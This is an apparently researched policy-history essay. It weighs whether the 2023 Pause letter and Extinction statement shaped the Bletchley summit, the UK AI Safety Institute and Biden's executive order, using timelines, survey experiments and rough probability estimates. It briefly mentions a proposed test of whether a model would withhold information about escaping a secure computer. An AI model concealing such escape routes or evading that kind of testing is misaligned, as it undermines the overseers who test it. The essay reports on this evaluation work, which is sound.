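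Other critics soon joined the DAIR Institute in complaining that warnings of extinction drew attention away from present harms. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, saw no evidence of an existential threat. He pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airports.

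Some critics also thought that talk of extinction served the industry. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. On this account, warnings of catastrophe attract investment by making AI look powerful, and put technology executives at the centre of policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation. Companies can then steer public debate towards future systems, and politicians write laws for those systems while neglecting ones already in use. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report a related complaint that people worried about extinction had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn regulators, academics and funders away from current harms.

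The Bletchley summit became a prominent target of criticism because most of its sessions on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios and wanted more attention to immediate risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted current problems to come first. Both men spoke for AI companies, so their objections complicate the claim that warnings of catastrophe served the industry. The warnings may have suited some firms but not others.

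The House of Lords later also described apocalyptic fears as exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Swoboda and colleagues find most steps of the argument unsupported. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that technology executives gained access through their money and power, as tobacco and energy executives had before them. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

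Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute. More importantly, the examples show only that politicians still acted on present harms. They might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-off between addressing present harms and preventing a catastrophe, for instance because cleaning biased training data may do little to prevent one.

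### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

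Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat, one read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

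The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
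| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Nearly all the ratings for immediate harms rose slightly or hardly moved, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

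The exception is the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms almost half a point less serious. The p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce the result. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment.

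The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or fraud, but weaker evidence about what happened in 2023. The control group had already lived through a year of warnings, so Hoes and Gilardi were measuring the effect of a few more. The distraction test also let participants rate every risk highly, so nobody had to choose between them.

### Attention inside governments

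Governments do have to choose which risks to address, because a committee has a limited number of hearings, a summit has one agenda, and an official who spends the week on loss of control cannot spend it on biased hiring software. The peer with five minutes to speak had to leave something out. *Nature*'s editors and the summit's critics worried mainly about this kind of choice, which an experiment on members of the public cannot reproduce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happened to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

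To measure the statements' effect on hearings, we need to estimate how many would have been held without them, as well as count those that were. Suppose a parliamentary committee held two hearings on AI in 2022, both about discrimination, and six in 2023, three about discrimination and three about extinction. Critics of the statements could cite the fall in discrimination's share from 100% to 50%, and defenders could cite its extra hearing. If the committee would otherwise have held five hearings about discrimination in 2023, the statements displaced two of them. If it would have held only two, discrimination gained one from the general rise in interest.

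Budgets and staff lists from before and after the statements would be more revealing, especially if they showed officials moving from work on algorithmic bias to work on frontier AI. The existing surveys offer only indirect evidence. Across their two surveys, Hatz and colleagues found that 83% of local officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation, so officials still had present harms in mind. In Sweden, too, articles about short-term risks increased the most.

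### Which warnings lead people to act?

Public concern puts more pressure on governments when people sign petitions or contact their representatives. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings would make 1,063 Americans most likely to do so. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's main test, this method forces people to choose between messages.

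Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, though one unpopular message lowered the mental health score. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found a similar obstacle in 2023. Of the people who disagreed with the Extinction statement, 36% said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change.

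The test only compares messages with each other, so the winning message might still persuade few people to act. The researchers did not record whether anyone later signed a petition. The result for a theme represented by three messages also depends heavily on their wording. Trippenbach and two of his three co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, and their paper advocates mobilising the public around jobs and children.

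Warnings of extinction may influence ministers even if they do little to mobilise voters. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public does not consider an issue important, policy depends mostly on elites and institutions. In their survey of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. If the Extinction statement contributed to policy in 2023, it therefore probably did so through the small number of people who planned the summit and the executive order, with little pressure from voters.

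## Did the statements lead to the UK summit and the first AI safety institute?

The case that the statements influenced policy looks strongest in Britain. Within about five months of the Extinction statement, Rishi Sunak quoted it in a speech, announced the world's first AI safety institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But his government was already working on AI before either statement appeared, and it may have decided to hold the summit before the Extinction statement came out on 30 May.

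The Extinction statement might have introduced existential risk into the British government's language, prompted the summit, shaped how ministers described the problem, or led to the institute. The dates nearly settle whether it had the first effect, but the other three are harder to judge.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the history of British AI policy for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Before ChatGPT, ministers and parliamentary committees mostly worried about bias, transparency and jobs. But in 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and a section at the end of the 2021 national AI strategy proposed future work on potentially catastrophic risks.

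| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government promises an AI taskforce |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper on AI regulation, as the Pause letter becomes widely known |
| April | The government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
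| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the Extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit during a visit to Washington |
| 12 June | Sunak says the three companies will give the government early or priority access to their models |
| June | Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, takes over the taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the Extinction statement and announces the institute |
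| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

In the white paper, ministers argued that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They wanted existing regulators to oversee how AI was used, not the technology itself. The taskforce they funded in April was mainly meant to help Britain build and use AI, or to "ensure sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models", although the government also hoped to become "a global standard bearer for AI safety".

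By November the taskforce had become a body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. GPT-4 and the Pause letter were both already public when the government's priorities began to change.

### Who first mentioned existential risk?

On 24 May, six days before the Extinction statement, Downing Street published a joint statement with the three chief executives. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) describes the risks they discussed as ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The publication of the Extinction statement therefore can't have introduced the government to the idea of existential threats from AI, so this claim fails its hoop test.

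The government heard the warning from the three executives in person, and would probably have heard it even if the Center for AI Safety had never published the Extinction statement. All three executives signed the statement, and the organisers may have approached them before the meeting. But the statement would matter only if the request for signatures led the executives to raise the subject.

The dates don't rule out the Pause letter as an influence, since it had been famous for eight weeks by then. Ritchie and colleagues report that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in a debate on data protection while arguing that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. So the letter had reached Parliament, but his speech isn't evidence of what persuaded Downing Street. GPT-4 had been public for even longer and could also have persuaded the government.

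The Extinction statement may still have made ministers talk about extreme risks more often. At London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". Comparing every ministerial speech on AI from April and May with those from June and July would test this weaker claim, but any change could also reflect the meeting with the executives.

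### When did Sunak decide to hold a summit?

Sunak announced the summit eight days after the Extinction statement. The statement could have prompted the summit only if he was still undecided on 30 May, when it was published, and accounts conflict about when he decided.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the most detailed account, based on two people with knowledge of the May meeting. After polite talk about the economy, they said, Sunak surprised the executives by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November.

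This account is puzzling because nobody outside the organisers' circle should have been able to read the Extinction statement until six days after the meeting. Sunak can't have meant the Pause letter, which none of the three had signed. Somebody may have shown him the Extinction statement early, in which case it could have influenced him before it was public. Or the two sources, speaking long afterwards, may have merged the meeting with a conversation in June. The invitation may then also date from June, and the date of the decision would be uncertain.

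Ritchie and colleagues describe the same month differently. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Vincent Manancourt, they write that the executives argued that the UK could lead an international summit. The two versions credit different people, but they are compatible if both sides came to the meeting with the idea. The official account doesn't mention a summit, but it records Sunak's view that the UK was "well placed to lead the international discussion" on AI safety, so he already wanted some kind of international role.

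Matt Clifford, an investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave MPs another account of the decision a week after the summit ended. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he dated the decision to "the summer", which could mean early June. He said that existing systems had surprised their own creators, and that companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4. He added that some people might use such powerful systems to cause harm, which made them a matter of public safety and possibly national security.

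Clifford gave these reasons when the chair asked him to define safety, and he mentioned neither open letter. The earlier interview example assumed a 50% chance of an unprompted mention if the statement contributed and a 10% chance if it didn't. With those figures, his omission would multiply the odds that the statement contributed by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, lowering a probability of 50% to 36%. This is modest evidence, because he had good reason to present the summit as a response to the technology rather than to a petition.

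| When Sunak decided | What the Extinction statement could have done |
|---|---|
| Before 24 May | It could have helped to publicise the summit, but could have prompted it only if he had seen an early copy |
| 24–29 May | The same, although the executives who were about to sign it may have talked him into a summit |
| 30 May–7 June | It could have tipped the decision |

A decision in late May fits these accounts best. Sunak announced the summit on a visit to the White House, and the UK government said that he and President Biden would take a coordinated approach to new technology. Officials usually prepare such announcements before the prime minister travels. But a promise to host a meeting five months later needs little preparation, so a decision in the first days of June remains possible. Sunak's briefing for the May meeting and the first draft of the June press release would probably show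 when the decision was made.

By 7 June the press office was certainly using the statement. The announcement, as reposted in SheCanCode's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, includes the words "Last week dozens of leading experts warned". Officials might have written that because the warning led to the summit, or because it was the most newsworthy way to introduce a summit they had already planned.

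The idea of an AI summit also predated the Extinction statement. A House of Lords committee had proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019, and members of the European Parliament had called for one earlier in the spring of 2023. The statement didn't include a call for one.

### How much does a quotation prove?

Sunak quoted the Extinction statement word for word in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave at the Royal Society on 26 October. He began with the government's own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and warned of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud. He read out the statement after raising the loss of human control "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then told people not to lose sleep over this risk, and added that some experts thought it would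 never happen.

Sunak's quotation of the statement in a major speech is some evidence that it shaped how his government described AI risk, but he might have quoted it anyway. The chance that he would quote it might be 60% if it did shape the government's thinking, and 40% if the government would have described the risk in much the same way without it. The chance is substantial even in the second case because a prime minister about to host a summit on extreme risks needs an authority to cite, and this statement was short, famous and signed by the people he had invited.

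**likelihood ratio = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5**

A reader who started at 50% should move to 60%, and one who started at 25% should move to 33%. The quotation provides less than 2 decibels of evidence, while decisive evidence requires about 30. Even if the second chance were only 20%, the ratio would be three, and those readers should move to 75% and 50%.

The references of 7 June, 12 June and 26 October also shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence, because a press office tends to reuse a line it finds useful. Counting them separately would multiply the first reader's odds by 1.5 three times, or about 3.4 in total, and take that reader to 77%.

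Sunak also argued that when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. This is a stated reason for a policy, but he had heard those developers discuss existential threats in person on 24 May, so he could have been responding to that meeting as easily as to the statement.

A week before the speech, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The summit's declaration did refer to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase quoted in *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung). Persuading other governments takes more effort than quoting a sentence, so Sunak probably cared about this framing, but his diplomacy is weak evidence of where he got it.

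The summit's scope has no obvious link to the Extinction statement. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the government limited it to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. The Extinction statement doesn't single out any class of model, while the Pause letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4. A closer source is the idea of "frontier AI regulation", which researchers, including one who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, developed in 2023.

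The summit covered more than extinction, despite its critics' fears. An attendee wrote in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* that the programme left a lot of room for other discussions. Clifford told MPs that one session opened with a demonstration of class bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

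### Where the institute came from

The AI Safety Institute was the taskforce renamed. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain this level of funding until the end of the decade. The original funding and the model of a small expert team, copied from the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce, were in place before the Extinction statement. The government had promised some kind of taskforce even before the Pause letter.

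So neither statement created the organisation, but one of them could have helped change its purpose. The change was under way by 24 May, when the government said the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety" as well as help improve public services. It went further in June with the appointment of Hogarth, who had warned against a careless race towards artificial general intelligence. The government also renamed his team the Frontier AI Taskforce.

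Hogarth had also signed the Pause letter, which gives that letter a more direct connection to the institute than the Extinction statement has. This does not establish that signing led to his appointment, because ministers could have chosen him for his published views or his experience as an investor, both of which he would have had without signing anything.

Mian gave MPs three reasons for the institute: companies in a hurry to sell their models might test them badly, companies should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of testing was so new that it needed public money. None of these reasons depends on a risk of extinction. A government worried only about cyber-attacks could have set up the institute for the same reasons.

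The earlier calculation assumed a 30% chance that Britain would have had no institute for five years without the statements. That looks high, because the taskforce had money and a mandate in April. The main uncertainty is what it would have done with them. It might have spent its £100 million on helping hospitals and ministries adopt AI, and left the testing to others.

### Companies, advisers and Brexit

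The AI companies had better access to Sunak than any open letter could provide. Two days after he met the three chief executives, he met the head of Google's parent company, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published suggestions for the taskforce in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (2023), which sketched a test of whether a model would withhold information about escaping from a secure computer.

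Companies also limited what the institute could do. TIME reports that the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The two sides agreed that the institute would test the models through an ordinary chat interface and that the companies would keep no logs. The institute needs the companies' goodwill, so it is easier to explain as a result of negotiation with them than as a result of a statement that proposed no institution.

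The companies and the statement are not fully separate causes, because the same three executives delivered the warning in private and then signed the public statement. The statement added little if the private warning was enough for Sunak, but it may have added a good deal if he needed to see that hundreds of independent scientists agreed.

Other explanations focus on advisers. A TIME profile credits Clifford with helping to design the taskforce in spring 2023, so he was close to the decisions at the right time. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), based on research by campaigning journalists at The Citizens, noted that DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. It also listed links between the taskforce's experts and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much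 of the research on AI catastrophe. The article referred readers to a Politico story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans.

These reports show who knew whom and who had funded whom, but they don't show that anyone changed a decision. Hogarth built up the taskforce's advisory board after he took over in June, so the experts on it can't have brought about the summit through that role, though they could have influenced the research that the taskforce presented at Bletchley. Even if the Center for AI Safety had never published its statement, people with the same worries would still have been advising the government.

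Sunak also wanted a bigger role for Britain after Brexit. The foreword to the white paper presented leaving the EU as a chance to become an "AI superpower". In June, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he was positioning Britain as a possible home for a global regulator. He told the Royal Society audience that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment. Gill doubted in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that voters would notice the summit, so winning votes is a less likely motive.

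This ambition explains why Sunak wanted to host a summit, but not why he chose safety as its subject. In March the same ambition had led to a white paper about growth and light regulation. GPT-4, the Pause letter and the executives' warnings could each have persuaded him between March and June that safety was the better subject. The Extinction statement came at the very end of that period.

### A change of approach without a change in the law

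In *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025), Sarah Cheung examined how the sense of crisis around AI altered policymakers' strategies, using a form of policy analysis that focuses on the role of ideas. She found that the UK changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She argues that the power to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct kind of power.

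Her finding supports the view that talk of existential threats mattered in Britain, but she traces the alarm to the release of generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 rather than to either statement. The statements were part of that alarm, along with Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and the executives' own warnings. An analysis of ideas can show that a new framing took hold, but many people were promoting this one at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the statements contributed.

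Ritchie and colleagues put more stress on continuity, describing a government that grew more concerned about catastrophe but kept its hands-off approach to regulation. Both accounts can be right, because attention, framing and institutions changed while the law stayed much the same. In the speech that quoted the Extinction statement, Sunak also said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

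At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration along with the EU, and governments commissioned a scientific report on AI safety. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford told MPs that this agreement was not binding and that in theory the parties could "walk away from it tomorrow".

### After Bletchley

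The government moved slightly closer to legislation in February 2024, when it accepted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models. Labour went further in its manifesto that summer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won the election, the King's Speech repeated the promise in vaguer terms. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the press reported that the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body.

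When Ritchie and colleagues published their history in 2025, the government had still not acted on the promise. They suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. If so, that fear influenced ministers more than a famous warning did.

The institute outlasted the government that founded it. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three before their public launch, although TIME noted that it often kept its results private and had yet to show that its tests made AI safer. The following month it became the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the change alongside a deal for Anthropic to help transform public services. That aim was close to what ministers had wanted from the taskforce in April 2023.

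The institute kept testing models after its name changed. In 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model and warned that the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure, according to CEPA, a think tank. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the institute as the anchor of Britain's leading role in international discussions of AI governance, which is close to the role Sunak wanted for the country in May 2023.

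## Did the statements shape the US executive order and its safety institute?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI four days after Rishi Sunak read out the Extinction statement in London. Biden's aides told the Associated Press that he had been alarmed by cloned voices, fake pictures of his dog and a Tom Cruise film, but they did not mention either open letter. Unlike the British government, which had quoted a statement without changing the law, Biden placed legal duties on AI companies. One of those duties closely resembles a request in the Pause letter.

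The resemblance could have arisen without the letter, because other people wanted the same rule and some of them had worked in the White House.

### First reactions in Washington

On 30 March 2023, a day after the Pause letter became widely known, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it. According to Fox News, she said the administration had already addressed many of the letter's concerns in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022. She referred five times to a "comprehensive process". When the reporter quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written that advanced AI would probably kill everyone on Earth, she laughed and complimented the reporter's delivery.

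She also said, "We have seen the letter," so it had reached the White House, but her answers don't show that it changed anyone's view or plans. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reported that week that lawmakers had mostly ignored the letter. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told TechTarget that many agencies were already acting on AI, and that the government needed to upgrade existing efforts rather than start again.

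Some work was under way before the letter, though a press secretary would probably say so even if the letter had caused alarm in private. Senator Gary Peters had held a hearing on AI on 8 March, two weeks before the date on the letter, and told Fox News that he planned a series of them. Max Tegmark later cited Senate hearings as a sign of the letter's success, but they had begun before it.

The Extinction statement got a more respectful answer. On 31 May a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took it seriously. According to the White House (2023) transcript, Kirby said officials were taking the matter "extremely seriously" and had done so since coming into office. As evidence he cited a meeting with the heads of AI companies, held several weeks before the statement.

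### From the May meeting to the order

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, warns a Senate committee about AI and biological weapons |
| 22 March | Date of the Pause letter |
| 19 April | Matheny proposes that companies should have to report large training runs |
| Early May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic |
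| 16 May | Sam Altman tells senators that he supports licensing |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the Extinction statement |
| 21 July | Biden announces voluntary commitments by AI companies |
| 19 September | Jeff Alstott of RAND testifies to the Senate about advanced AI |
| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 November | Harris announces the US AI Safety Institute |

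At the May meeting, officials told the four companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on AI. Reed's office then drew up a list of commitments with the companies. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI that June, said on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024) that the companies agreed to have independent testers check systems for security risks and bias before release, and to publish reports on the results.

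The Extinction statement appeared too late to start this process. It might still have made the companies more willing to make promises, or led officials to ask for more, but only the drafts from May and June could show whether it did. The Pause letter and the release of GPT-4 both came early enough to have prompted the May meeting.

Biden then turned some of the companies' promises into obligations. Buchanan said the order used the Defense Production Act, which he called a "wartime authority", to make sure the companies carried out safety tests. Politico's profile suggests that the failure of a privacy bill in Congress in 2022 had moved technology policy towards the president's own powers.

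### Which parts of the order were new?

The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. It reads more like the 2022 blueprint than the Extinction statement. Much of the order also draws on earlier government work, as the table shows.

| Part of the order | Earlier source |
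|---|---|
| Protecting civil rights and privacy | The blueprint, October 2022 |
| Standards for testing AI, written by the standards agency NIST | NIST's voluntary risk framework, January 2023 |
| Computing resources for researchers | A federal plan for a National AI Research Resource, early 2023 |
| Labelling and watermarking | The EU's draft law of 2021 and Chinese rules from January 2023, for AI-generated content |
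| Measures against AI-assisted biological weapons | Matheny's Senate testimony, 8 March 2023 |
| Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Matheny's Senate testimony, 19 April 2023 |

The table lists a source from before the Pause letter for everything except the reporting duty. But the government was already treating computing power as a way to control AI in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Buchanan, who worked on those controls, explained the reasoning in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. Research from 2020 had found that AI models improved predictably as developers used more computing power, and the language model GPT-3 persuaded him that this would continue. He and a few colleagues brought that belief to the White House in 2021.

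In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said the order took much of the blueprint's vision and made it "more concrete". He had a reason to stress continuity, because the interviewer had just told him that an earlier panelist thought the administration's AI documents seemed to come from different governments. The table mostly supports him, but the order's requirement to tell the government about training runs was not in the blueprint.

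### Who proposed the reporting duty?

The order required a company to notify the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as adding two numbers). The company also had to report how it protected the model from theft and what its safety tests had found. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report the cluster.

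The Pause letter called for oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, which is close to what Biden ordered. The order's reporting threshold was about five times the computing power that outside researchers estimated was used to train GPT-4, so both texts covered systems beyond GPT-4. But the letter asked companies to pause training such systems, while the order let them continue if they reported it.

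The reporting duty more closely resembles a proposal that Matheny made four weeks after the letter. In testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee on 19 April, he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report "large AI computing clusters, training runs" and trained models. The order used the same law to require much the same information, although Matheny had been advising the Defense Department and Biden gave the job to the Commerce Department. The letter did not name any law that a president could use.

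Matheny (2023) had warned about advanced AI before the letter, citing large-scale disinformation and the design of biological weapons in his testimony of 8 March. He had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House until June 2022, so he knew the officials and the legal tools. The letter may have encouraged him to propose the reporting duty in April, or made senators more receptive, but the release of GPT-4 could have had the same effects.

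His colleague Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, wanted something stricter. On the day of Matheny's April testimony, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman later said Alstott made that request because the plan was unfinished.

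The following month, Altman backed licensing in the Senate, as CNAS (2023), a security think tank, noted. The order didn't include licensing, and Buchanan emphasised that it didn't limit what companies could develop. If RAND's researchers influenced the order, they got the reporting duty but not the stronger measure that Alstott had circulated.

The best evidence that the statements influenced the executive order concerns its drafting. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny demanding details about the drafting. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged shortly before the signing that RAND was helping the White House, and a spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts,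 particularly for Section 4, which contains the reporting duty.

Cruz's letter is partisan, and in much of it he accuses the administration of using AI policy to censor Americans. But his account of the drafting is specific, and RAND disputed how much it had helped, not whether it had. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between two texts, because it places particular people with the officials as they wrote the order.

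Cruz's other main argument is weaker. He observed that the order included all six recommendations in Alstott's September 2023 testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping with the draft by then, Alstott may have been recommending measures he knew the White House was considering. The match would then result from RAND's involvement and wouldn't be evidence that the testimony persuaded anyone.

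### What Biden's advisers say moved him

The fullest account from the week of the order is the Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen fake images of himself and heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media and didn't want to repeat the mistake. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled Biden's instruction to move faster than "a normal government pace".

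Reed also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed joked that the president, who was already worried about AI, "saw plenty more to worry about". The film can't have started the policy, because it came out in July 2023, two months after the meeting with the company heads.

Biden gave a similar explanation. Buchanan recalled the president saying at the signing that he had been unable to tell a deepfake of himself from the real thing. This helps explain why he gave priority to labels and watermarks, but not the duty to report training runs, which would do little to stop someone from faking his voice with an existing model.

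Reed said that a visit from Tristan Harris and two colleagues in the spring of 2023 had hardened his views. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, ran the Center for Humane Technology. The visitors warned that AI would soon exploit holes in computer code and imitate human voices, and Harris said that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Harris also signed the Pause letter, so, as in Sunak's case, a senior official heard a warning in person from someone who signed a public statement. But Reed knew Harris's organisation well, having helped to set it up, and could have met him without the letter.

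Buchanan had a better opportunity to mention the statements. In late 2025, ChinaTalk asked him how different groups came to take AI seriously. He named the 2020 research on computing power, GPT-3, ChatGPT and a 2023 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, but neither statement. Under the estimates used for Matt Clifford's similar omission, one omission lowers the probability that the statements mattered from 50% to 36%, and two independent omissions lower it to 24%. Reed and Buchanan worked together, so their accounts aren't fully independent, and the right figure is probably between 24% and 36%.

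Both men also have reasons to prefer their own accounts. Reed spent the years before Biden's election campaigning about social media and children, so he may have seen AI as a continuation of the same problem. Buchanan's account makes his own team look far-sighted. He has also advised Anthropic since leaving government, which might make him more favourable to warnings from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, yet he didn't mention the statement Amodei signed.

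The president heard from many others. TheBlaze, citing NBC News, reported that Biden asked Barack Obama to advise his staff, and that Obama kept in touch with Reed and Zients about the order. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with existing harms. Their concerns take up far more of the order than extinction does. Reed told Politico that the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about homemade biological weapons.

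### Politico's reports on fellows and funders

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023, two weeks before the order. It described the influence of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. One fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Others worked for three senators heading the majority leader's efforts on AI legislation.

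The people named in the article disputed much of what it implied.

| What Bordelon reported | Reply |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon and gave it nearly $3 million in 2022 | Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows |
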